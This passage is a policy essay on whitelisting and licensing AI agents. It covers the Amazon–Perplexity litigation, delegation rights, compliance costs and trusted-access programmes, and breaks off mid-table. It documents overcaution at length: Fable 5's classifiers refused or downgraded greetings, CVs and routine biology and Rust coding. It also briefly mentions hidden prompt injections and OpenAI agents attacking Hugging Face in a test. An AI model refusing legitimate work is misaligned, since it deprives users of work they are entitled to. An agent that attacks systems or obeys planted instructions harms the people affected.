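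These tests check whether an agent behaves politely, and an agent could pass them all and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. They also favour established operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that the list is centralised, since an operator has to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive and relists them when they return. A new agent with forty users may therefore fail to qualify even if it behaves perfectly.

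### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

An agent can avoid all these checks by working through its user's own browser, where its requests look like the user's. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of covertly entering private accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't see its advertisements.

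In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She held that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban.

The appeals court's decision depended on how the software communicates. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next click. The browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon, but Perplexity's servers never do. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool. Perplexity had therefore probably not broken the federal law against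 computer hacking or its Californian counterpart.

The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses how narrow the ruling is. It covers only the two hacking laws, so Amazon can still sue over breach of its terms of service. A more autonomous agent, or one whose operator's servers contact the website directly, might lead to a different result. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. It found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Amazon also complained that the assistant might not choose the best product, an argument the court found weak and abstract.

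On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

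The case is still undecided. On 1 December 2026 the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. For now, an American website can keep a whitelist of agents and block the others by technical means or through its terms of service, but it can't rely on hacking law against an unlisted agent that runs in a customer's browser.

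On 20 September Amazon began blocking a second agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, that it appears to store customers' login details, and that agents of this kind bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. An independent examiner could settle the disagreement about login details. The complaint about personalised pages concerns Amazon's sales, so a safety certificate shouldn't depend on it.

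### A right of access for certified agents

A website that judges the safety of agents competing with its own business can present a commercial refusal as a safety measure. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests that a certificate should limit the website's power to refuse. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do what she may already do by hand. She can revoke the delegation at any time, and the agent acts in her name and gains no powers that she lacks. The right does not entitle anyone to copy a site's data or bypass its security.

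Three possible arrangements differ in who decides which AI agents a customer can use on a website. Under platform control, the website may exclude any agent. Under user control, the customer may use any agent. Under certified delegation, the website must admit an agent that meets a published standard and may refuse the rest.

The argument comes from the economics of hold-up, where one party invests first and the other can then demand a share of the return. In an invented example, adapting a shopping agent to one large store would cost a developer $6 million and create $10 million of value for the developer and its users. The agent would also cause $3 million in fraud losses for the store and other people unless the developer spent another $1 million on security.

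- Under platform control, the store can wait until the $6 million has been spent and then demand half of the $10 million. The developer would be left with $5 million, a loss of $1 million. It foresees this and never builds the agent.
- Under user control, the developer builds the agent and its side gains $4 million. It has no reason to pay for security, because the $3 million of fraud falls on others. The overall gain is $1 million.
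- Under certified delegation, the developer has to pay for the security to get its certificate. The store must then admit the agent. The developer's side gains $3 million, and nobody suffers the fraud.

The result depends on the figures. If the fraud cost $12 million and nothing could prevent it, the store would be right to exclude the agent. Zhang and Xu accept this and use simulations to illustrate their model, not to estimate the effects of a real dispute. They expect platform control to be more attractive on a private messaging service, where an agent reads messages from people who never agreed to it, than in a store.

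The proposed standard would require an agent to collect only the data it needs, respect limits on traffic, keep reliable logs, and have a plan for stolen credentials and hidden malicious instructions. Certificates would cover particular tasks. If a patient let an agent use her account on a hospital's website, a certificate for reading test results would not allow it to cancel an operation. She would have to confirm each irreversible action.

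The website could still suspend a certified agent, but only on documented evidence such as abnormal traffic or a verified privacy breach. Emergency suspensions would have a time limit, and the developer could appeal. Zhang and Xu would make a website liable for excluding certified agents arbitrarily, and a certifier liable for grossly negligent reviews.

In most of the schemes so far, a certificate is necessary for admission but doesn't guarantee it. Here, a website would have to admit any certified agent, including ones it has good reason to fear if the standard is too lenient. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight, because websites have a conflict of interest and governments may update the rules too slowly. California's new register of auditors could eventually supply such auditors, but no law there obliges Amazon to accept their certificates.

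### Payments, marketplaces and public buyers

Card companies have more control over shopping agents than most websites do, because a purchase normally needs the card company's approval. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a shop check an agent's signature and see whether the agent is there to browse or pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and gives them a token that replaces the customer's card number. A token can be restricted to one agent and cancelled without replacing the card.

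These schemes help to establish who the agent is and whether the customer approved the purchase, but not how well the agent's model resists manipulation. An unregistered agent can also enter a card number supplied by its user in the ordinary payment form, and the payment will look like any other online purchase. Card companies could discourage this by making shops bear the losses from fraud by unregistered agents, which would give the shops a reason to detect them.

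App stores check products before customers can install them. Apple reviews every app for its store, and Amazon and Microsoft run marketplaces where businesses can buy AI agents. But a review covers only the submitted app, while the model usually runs on the developer's servers and can be replaced after the review. To enforce certificates, a marketplace would need the same continuing check as the hospitals' gateway. Users can also open most AI services in a web browser, which no app store controls.

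A public buyer can require certification by writing it into a contract. The US government has long done this for cloud security through FedRAMP, which lists the services that have passed its review for use by federal agencies. The review covers how well a service protects government data, so a listed service could still contain a model that gives dangerous advice. Governments could add tests of the model's behaviour without passing a law that binds private customers. Vendors might then sell the certified version to all customers, because keeping two versions is expensive. Vendors that sell nothing to the state can ignore the list, and officials can bypass it by pasting documents into a chatbot on a personal phone.

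### How long the delay lasts

Open-weight models limit what all these admission points can achieve. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models. If a certifier rejects a closed model in January because of its hacking skills, anyone may be able to download a similarly skilled model between May and August and stop it from refusing harmful requests.

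These gaps are averages or results for particular models, so they don't predict when a given dangerous ability will become public. A model can match another on a set of tests and still be worse at the dangerous task. A delay of a few months can still be valuable, because it gives the vetted partners who received Mythos 5 time to find and fix flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. The same delay is worth much less against a biological weapon if developing a vaccine takes longer.

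A whitelist can still protect the members of the network that enforces it when uncertified models are running elsewhere. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, the hospitals' gateway will block his agent from reading patient records or proposing a change of medication, however capable the agent is. This works without catching him or controlling his computer.

The gateway can't stop an attacker from using an uncertified agent to write emails that trick a nurse into revealing her password, or to search the gateway itself for flaws, so members still need defences against attackers who never ask to be admitted. The gateway also doesn't protect people outside the network. If the same model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims include people who never dealt with a hospital, website or card company that checks certificates.

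Most admission points protect only their own members and customers, so they fit poorly with Friedman's case for licensing, which rests on harm to strangers. Controls on chips are the main exception, because they could stop a dangerous model from being trained or run.

### Whether licensing is feasible

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing AI models is infeasible because the methods for building them are widely known and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A licensing authority would therefore have to watch a growing number of developers in many countries, and it would fail if even one of them published its model's weights.

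Supporters of chip controls reply that the largest models depend on scarce hardware. Keep the Future Human compares the computing power these models need to enriched uranium, since both are expensive and hard to produce. Software can cross a border in seconds, but a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide and takes a large company to build. On this view, an authority can ignore most developers and license the few that can train a frontier model.

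The two sides are partly talking about different models. Scarce chips make it feasible to control the first developers to reach a new ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies mainly to developers who reach it later with less computing power. The gap of four to seven months suggests the later developers are close behind. US restrictions on exporting the most advanced chips to China, in place since 2022, may have slowed the Chinese developers but didn't stop them from coming close to the frontier.

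Aguirre concedes that his scheme would weaken over time. As chips become faster, a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single chips. Better algorithms might require a lower limit, or make the amount of computing largely irrelevant. If the computing needed for a certain ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in five years. To keep that ability under licence, the authority would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 32, and many companies would then need a licence for the first time.

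The scheme also needs the cooperation of rival governments. Aguirre would begin with separate decisions by the United States and China not to build superintelligence, followed by an agreement that each could verify. Without such an agreement, a developer that was refused a licence in one country could train the same model in another, and people in the first country could download it.

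## Costs to developers and competition

Each time an authority lowers its threshold, more companies have to pay for certification, and the newly covered companies are usually smaller. They have to pay fees, complete paperwork, and cover the cost of testing and repairs, and they lose sales while they wait for a finished product to be certified. They also have to keep money in reserve because they don't know when the certifier will decide or whether the rules will change. These costs prevent some projects from starting, and companies' accounts don't include that loss.

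### Why fixed costs favour large sellers

Suppose a certificate costs every applicant $5 million. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 50% for one that earns $10 million. If both charge each hospital $500,000 a year, the large company has 1,000 customers and the small one has 20. To recover the cost within a year, the large company has to add $5,000 to each hospital's bill, while the small one has to add $250,000 and could lose its customers even if its agent is safer.

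The advantage comes from higher sales per certificate, not from company size itself. A large company with fifty products that earn $10 million each would also spend half its revenue on certification if every product needed its own certificate, though sharing staff and procedures across products would save something.

The cost of a certificate can also stop a project before it starts. For example, a vendor might consider an agent that would cost $4 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it will bring in $12 million, so the expected gain is $2 million. A $5 million certificate, which the vendor would buy only if the agent worked, adds $2.5 million to the expected cost. The project now has an expected loss of $500,000, so the vendor drops it. The certifier's records would not show this loss because it never refused a certificate. ITIF (2021), an American think tank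 critical of the EU's AI Act, expected the Act to deter investment in start-ups and drive founders abroad, but left these effects out of its cost estimate because it could not quantify them.

### What a delay costs

A company that has to wait three months to sell a product that would earn $10 million a year loses about $2.5 million in sales. That is a quarter of annual revenue for the small company, which sells nothing else and still has to pay its staff, but only 0.5% for the large company.

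A licensing review of a few weeks could take up much of the time a new model would spend in the lead. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of those seven weeks, and a 45-day review about 90%.

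These percentages apply to a developer that waits while its competitors don't. If every developer has to wait 30 days, all releases move back together and each model still gets its seven weeks. A developer loses its place only to a competitor with a shorter wait, such as a foreign company outside the regime. An authority that wants fair competition should therefore make waits equal as well as short. It can also shorten the delay by running its review alongside the developer's own final tests.

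Unpredictable waits do more damage than predictable waits of the same average length. A start-up with $8 million in the bank that spends $800,000 a month can survive for ten months without sales. If every review takes six months, it will still have money when its review ends. If four reviews in five take four and a half months and the fifth takes a year, the average is still six months, but one such start-up in five will run out of money before its review ends.

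Companies have the same difficulty when they don't know when a law will apply. Under the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, the start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules would have depended on a later Commission decision. The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, objected that its members could not plan. The final law has fixed dates.

### Disputed estimates for the EU AI Act

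*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

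Mueller based his figures on a study for the Commission by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, and CEPS accused him of misusing it. The study had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) says he seems to have applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems. The study assumed that these were 10% of the total, which would reduce his €31 billion to about €3 billion. Even that would be too high, because the 17% was for a company that did none of the required work beforehand, and most companies already check the accuracy of their systems.

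The €400,000 figure depends on the quality management system that the Act requires. CEPS had estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it €71,400 a year, and it thinks Mueller probably just added the €71,400 to the €330,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had such procedures. An established maker of medical devices might pay almost nothing extra, but a two-year-old start-up would probably pay the full amount, so leaving the cost out hides the burden on the companies that matter most for competition. Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's analysis and described the think tank's as the work of a lobbyist.

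Most small companies would pay nothing because their systems are not high-risk, according to the Commission's assessment, cited by Ireland's Department of Enterprise. For a company with 50 workers and a high-risk system, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act, estimates an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

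Developers of large general-purpose models face much smaller costs in proportion to their investment. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the rules then under negotiation. It assumed that the developer would pay five extra people San Francisco salaries for at least three months to test the model, hire outside evaluators, and write the documentation. Compliance would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of €2 billion.

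The Future Society's conclusion that stricter rules would not hinder innovation may hold for the few developers in its calculation, but it doesn't follow for smaller ones. If a company had spent €2 million on a specialised model, the same €820,000 would be 41% of its investment. All these figures are forecasts based on drafts of the law. Nobody has yet measured the cost of certifying high-risk systems under the Act, because the requirements won't apply until December 2027.

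### Waiting for medical-device certificates

The EU's medical-device rules, which would cover the hospital agent, have applied longer. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021, and notified bodies had to recertify many devices already on sale. By 2023 it was clear that they would not finish in time and that hospitals might run short of devices. EU legislators therefore moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

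A certificate costs about the same for a medical device that sells fifty units a year as for one that sells fifty thousand, so a manufacturer that doesn't want to pay for both will tend to drop the one that sells less, even if some patients have no substitute for it. An AI vendor would have the same reason to certify its agent for adult wards but not for children's wards.

### The price of selling cloud services to the US government

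Eight cloud providers gave estimates of what they spent between 2020 and 2022 on authorisation under FedRAMP, the American government's security review for cloud services. The estimates, published in *Cloud Security* (2024) by GAO, Congress's auditor, ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One small business put its cost at $3 million, including staff, contractors, an outside assessor and changes to its infrastructure. Another provider reported $367,000 but had counted only the assessor, so the lower estimates probably understate the full cost.

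A provider could apply to a joint board, which took only the services it chose to prioritise, or persuade a federal agency to sponsor it. The sponsor had to review the evidence and accept the risk, which agencies estimated cost them $12,000 to $706,000 each time. Providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. A start-up with no government customers therefore had to persuade an agency to sponsor it before it could get permission to sell to the government, unless the board prioritised its service.

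By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 others waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). That summer, the government closed the joint board's authorisation route before a replacement was ready. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this left companies with no clear way to proceed after they had spent time and money on that route.

GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, says the average authorisation time then fell from over a year to about five weeks. In Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, says fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff were working on assessments at the end of 2024. He moved almost everyone else to that work, cleared the backlog in six months and cut the average final review from a year to under 30 days, with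 the smallest staff and budget in over a decade. Much of the delay evidently came from how the office was organised rather than from the difficulty of the examination.

Waterman's 30 days cover only the final review, not the preparation. In IT Brew's *Meet the startup helping businesses get FedRAMP certified*, Irina Denisenko says that when she worked at Class, an education software company, she learned that certification would take five years, so she helped Class buy a company that was already certified. She now runs a business that guides other companies through the process, which gives her a reason to stress how hard it is. But the purchase shows how an expensive certificate can encourage mergers by making a company worth buying for its certificate alone.

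A faster route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor and replaces a long checklist of controls with security indicators. Its security director, Nicole Thompson, hopes that start-ups with little capital will use it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). After two pilots, Perplexity became the first company certified under the full process at roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Perplexity can afford to fight Amazon in court, so its success is weak evidence that a ten-person company could follow. FedRAMP's assessors also check security practices against known criteria, whereas an open-ended search for jailbreaks may take longer.

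### Whether incumbents want to be licensed

Friedman warned that established members of a trade would press for licensing to keep newcomers out. Critics suspected the same motive when OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023. An established developer can afford a $5 million certificate more easily than its challengers, and its engineers will probably help write the standard. It would benefit from the barrier even if it had sought licensing out of concern for safety.

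The industry's later conduct doesn't settle the question. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American and international rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while laws closer to companies' existing practices passed. California's SB 1047 met significant industry resistance before the governor vetoed it. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition. California's legislators also dropped it from a later bill, but Illinois kept it. Companies that only wanted the highest possible barrier would have supported these requirements.

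However, a self-interested incumbent would prefer a rule that requires what it already does to the highest possible barrier. If the leading developers each spend $5 million on testing a model anyway, a law that makes this testing compulsory costs them nothing extra but costs a new competitor $5 million. A developer might support modest rules and oppose strict ones for this reason, or because it cares about safety and thinks the strict rules are badly designed. Legislators can't tell which from its lobbying, but they can ask whether each requirement reduces a danger and whether a small, careful developer could meet it.

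### Open-weight developers and academics

A company that sells access to a closed model can pass the cost of a certificate on to its customers, but an open-weight developer gives the model away and may have no customers to charge. People who download the model also publish their own fine-tuned versions, each of which would need a certificate. Certifying 200 of them at $5 million each would cost $1 billion, so almost all would stay off the whitelist.

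For ordinary uses, certifying the finished product solves most of this problem. A vendor that builds a hospital agent on an open-weight model earns money from it and can pay for the examination, while the model stays free to download. This doesn't help when the model is dangerous enough to need its own licence. A certifier who tests such a model with its refusals removed may have to reject it, which is a bigger problem for the developer than the fee.

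Keeping open-weight models off a whitelist also weakens competition among closed ones. A customer who dislikes the price of a closed model can switch to a free open-weight model that is nearly as good. If certification delayed only open-weight models by three months, the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models would grow to seven.

University researchers often have no revenue or product, and some need uncertified models for their work. For example, researchers testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning had to break them. A whitelist of products on sale would not affect this work, but a licence for developing models, or chips that run only certified programs, could stop it. The EU AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A licensing law could do the same but require researchers to keep powerful models in a closed environment, because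 models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Ways to lower the barrier

Legislators can exempt companies below a certain revenue, or models trained with less than a certain amount of computing. A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it may exempt one with a dangerous model. A compute threshold is more closely related to how dangerous a model is, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. An authority could exempt only companies below the revenue threshold whose models are also below the compute threshold.

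Any threshold also discourages growth just below it. If the $5 million certificate becomes compulsory at $100 million in revenue, a company that earns $99 million would lose money by accepting another $2 million in orders. A fee of 1% of revenue, capped at $5 million, avoids this sudden cost. A company with $10 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and someone else would have to pay for the rest of its examination.

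Lighter paperwork for small companies is another option. The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus extended a simplified quality management system from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. It also simplified their technical documentation, which Eunews (2025) reports should save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package of digital measures could save up to €5 billion by 2029, a figure sometimes attributed to the changes to the AI Act alone, including by the German AI Association.

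Simpler paperwork should not mean a lower safety standard, because a wrong dose from a small vendor is as harmful as one from a large vendor. Staged requirements can reduce the initial cost without lowering the standard, by limiting how much harm the product could do. A new vendor might pay $200,000 for a certificate covering discharge letters on two wards, with a nurse checking every letter. It would pay for the full examination only when it wanted to supply all twelve hospitals, and by then it would have some income and a record of real use.

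Small vendors could also rely on a certifier's earlier work. FSCAC, an advisory committee on FedRAMP, drafted a proposal to let small cloud providers build on a large provider's approved security controls and pay only for an assessment of what they add. In the same way, the vendor of the hospital agent could build it on a language model that a certifier has already examined. The certifier would still have to test the agent's own instructions and tools. The vendor would depend on the model's developer, which might raise its prices or launch a competing agent.

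Finally, the public or the industry as a whole could pay for testing. At $5 million each, 40 examinations a year would cost $200 million, about 13 times the current budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. If the developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.2% of revenue would cover the cost. Like the central fund in Gujarat, the levy would also stop developers from choosing and paying their own examiners. Free examinations might attract applicants who aren't ready, a problem that agencies reported to GAO even when providers were paying. To discourage this, the levy could cover only the first attempt, and developers could pay for repeats.

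### What honest firms gain

Certification can also make careful companies better off. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they pay a price that reflects average quality, which may be too low for the makers of good products. The economist Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum quality standard can improve such a market.

An invented market with three kinds of hospital agent, sold in equal numbers, illustrates the idea. The figures are per hospital per year.

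| Agent | Value to the hospital | Cost to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Middling | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Poor | $10,000 | $5,000 |

If hospitals can't tell the three vendors' agents apart, they will pay at most the average value, about $57,000. The good vendor can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. The average value of the remaining two agents is $35,000, so the middling vendor leaves too. Only the poor agent is left, and each sale creates just $5,000 more in value than the agent costs to supply.

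If the law bans the poor agent, the average value of the other two is $80,000. That covers both vendors' costs, so both stay in the market, and the good vendor gains from the rule even though it must obey it. One sale of each agent creates a combined $50,000 more in value than the two cost.

The price of the certificate can cancel this gain. If the certificate adds $8,000 per hospital, the good vendor's costs rise to $78,000 and it still sells, but if the certificate adds $15,000, those costs exceed $80,000 and the vendor leaves the market again. Vendors with few customers leave first because they must recover the same fee from fewer hospitals.

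In Leland's model, a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality and get little value from poor products, when quality is cheap to improve, and when higher prices don't drive many buyers away. Hospitals buying medical agents probably meet the first condition. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low, because scarcity raises prices. This supports Friedman's worry about who writes the rules.

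Licensing isn't necessary in this example. If the good and middling agents carried a reliable voluntary certificate, hospitals would pay $80,000 for a certified agent, and anyone who wanted the poor one could still buy it for up to $10,000. Total value would be $5,000 higher than under the ban. But an inaccurate seal like TRUSTe's, which was more common among untrustworthy sites, would have steered buyers towards the wrong product. The calculation also leaves out harm to people other than the buyer. If each poor agent caused more than $5,000 of such harm, banning it would be better than certifying the others.

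## Costs to users and how strict to be

Users also lose out under a whitelist, even if they take no part in certification. They may have to wait for a better system or go without it, pay more for the systems that remain, or find that an approved system refuses part of their work. How strict the examination should be depends on how these losses compare with the harm it prevents.

Delays do harm that nobody records. If a new agent would prevent ten dosing errors a month across the twelve hospitals, a three-month review would let about thirty errors happen, and no patient will know the review was the reason. Some delays have already happened. Anthropic gave selected organisations its first Mythos model in April 2026, two months before the public got Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release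 in July.

A refusal can also raise prices. If one agent costs each hospital $60,000 a year, its only rival costs $80,000, and the certifier refuses the cheaper one, the network pays $240,000 a year more. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the cheaper agent was dangerous.

Some users go without an approved model because they can't accept its conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic stores all requests to the model for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

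### How often Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model

Press reports give two very different rates for how often Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The higher rate comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* gives the lower rate, 0.05% of queries, and credits it to Anthropic, citing a Fast Company article. The launch announcement and Anthropic's two later posts about the safeguards don't contain that figure.

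Both figures could be right, because a session can contain many queries. If 5% of sessions each had one flagged query and the average session had 100 queries, 0.05% of queries would be flagged. A hundred queries would be a long conversation for a person but not for an agent. The 0.05% figure may also be a mistake, if someone wrote 5% as 0.05 and later added a percent sign. The session figure is safer to use because Anthropic published it directly. A third figure, 0.03% of traffic, isn't comparable because it was Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguard against building rival models.

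All three are averages, and they reveal little about the people whose work is in a restricted field. Outside testers found much higher rates on professional and scientific tasks, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports:

| Tester or test | Tasks | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8%, mostly science questions |
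| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also measured how much the refusals affected scores. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have missed a restriction that severely limited the model's usefulness to biologists.

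Fallback reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Some of this gap may be because the flagged tasks were harder.

### Complaints and corrections

Complaints began within a day of the launch. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that a greeting had triggered a refusal. Developments Today lists sheep RNA data, a CV and shopping lists among the harmless material that set off the safeguards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set them off with standard cancer terms, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, and the software developer Osmani did so with a statistics calculator for clinical trials. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a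 little too trigger-happy". People post the most absurd refusals, so these examples don't show how common such mistakes were. They do suggest that the classifiers often reacted to a topic rather than to a dangerous request.

Anthropic made the problem worse for programmers in June, when it added a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. It admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. According to *False Positives*, programmers working in C, C++ and Rust were particularly affected, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block or a fallback. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a classifier that reacts to it will flag many normal programs. In one case, a request to look for unused lines of code caused Fable 5 to switch to Opus.

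Anthropic's first correction, on 11 June, replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can target fewer requests and make fewer mistakes. A visible safeguard may therefore leave some users without an answer, but it is still the better choice because a user who knows that a weaker model answered can check the answer or go elsewhere.

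Biologists had to wait until 7 August for Anthropic to remove most of the fallbacks that sent biology queries from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The update was meant to help mainly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

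Some of these requests are hard to classify even with unlimited time. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier can't determine from the request for the toxin alone whether the result will be a medicine or a poison.

Later models refused fewer harmless requests, but still refused some. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws. But because it is better at hacking, Anthropic also gave it a wider safety margin and expected it to keep blocking some harmless work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models.

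Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, argues that this arrangement limits ordinary users to the abilities of the fallback model, however good the main model becomes. He is right about the restricted fields. He also suspected the limit would stay at Opus 4.8's level, but by August Fable 5's biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. The limit rises when developers judge that a stronger model is safe to use as the fallback.

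### Access for trusted partners

A developer can reduce false refusals by checking the user as well as the request. A trusted-access programme is in effect a whitelist of people and organisations. Its members get the model with fewer safeguards, and everyone else gets the restricted version.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the existing members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure. It also planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the hacking safeguards. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the export controls, the government allowed a set of American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would similarly give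 only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Defenders outside these groups get some indirect protection. Suppose a small hospital uses a common web browser and a booking system that its own staff wrote. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in the browser, the hospital benefits without having access to Mythos 5. But no partner is likely to examine the booking system. If the hospital had asked Fable 5 to examine it at launch, the request would probably have gone to Opus 4.8, which is far worse at hacking than Mythos 5. The hospital can now search its code with Fable 5.1, but it still can't get an exploit to test whether a flaw is serious.

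Drug researchers may have lost even more. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. For most such requests, outside laboratories got Opus 4.8 instead. If Anthropic's own figures are roughly right, the restriction delayed useful research. It also gave Anthropic, which is investigating the candidates itself, an advantage over laboratories that have to apply to it for access.

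Trusted access tends to favour large, well-known organisations, because they can prove who they are and afford to apply. Small hospitals, independent security researchers and foreign universities may need access more. A fair programme would therefore publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

### Choosing the pass mark

Suppose 10,000 AI models apply for certification and 2% of them are unsafe. The examination rejects 90% of the unsafe models, but also 10% of the safe ones.

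| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Safe models | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Total | 8,840 | 1,160 | 10,000 |

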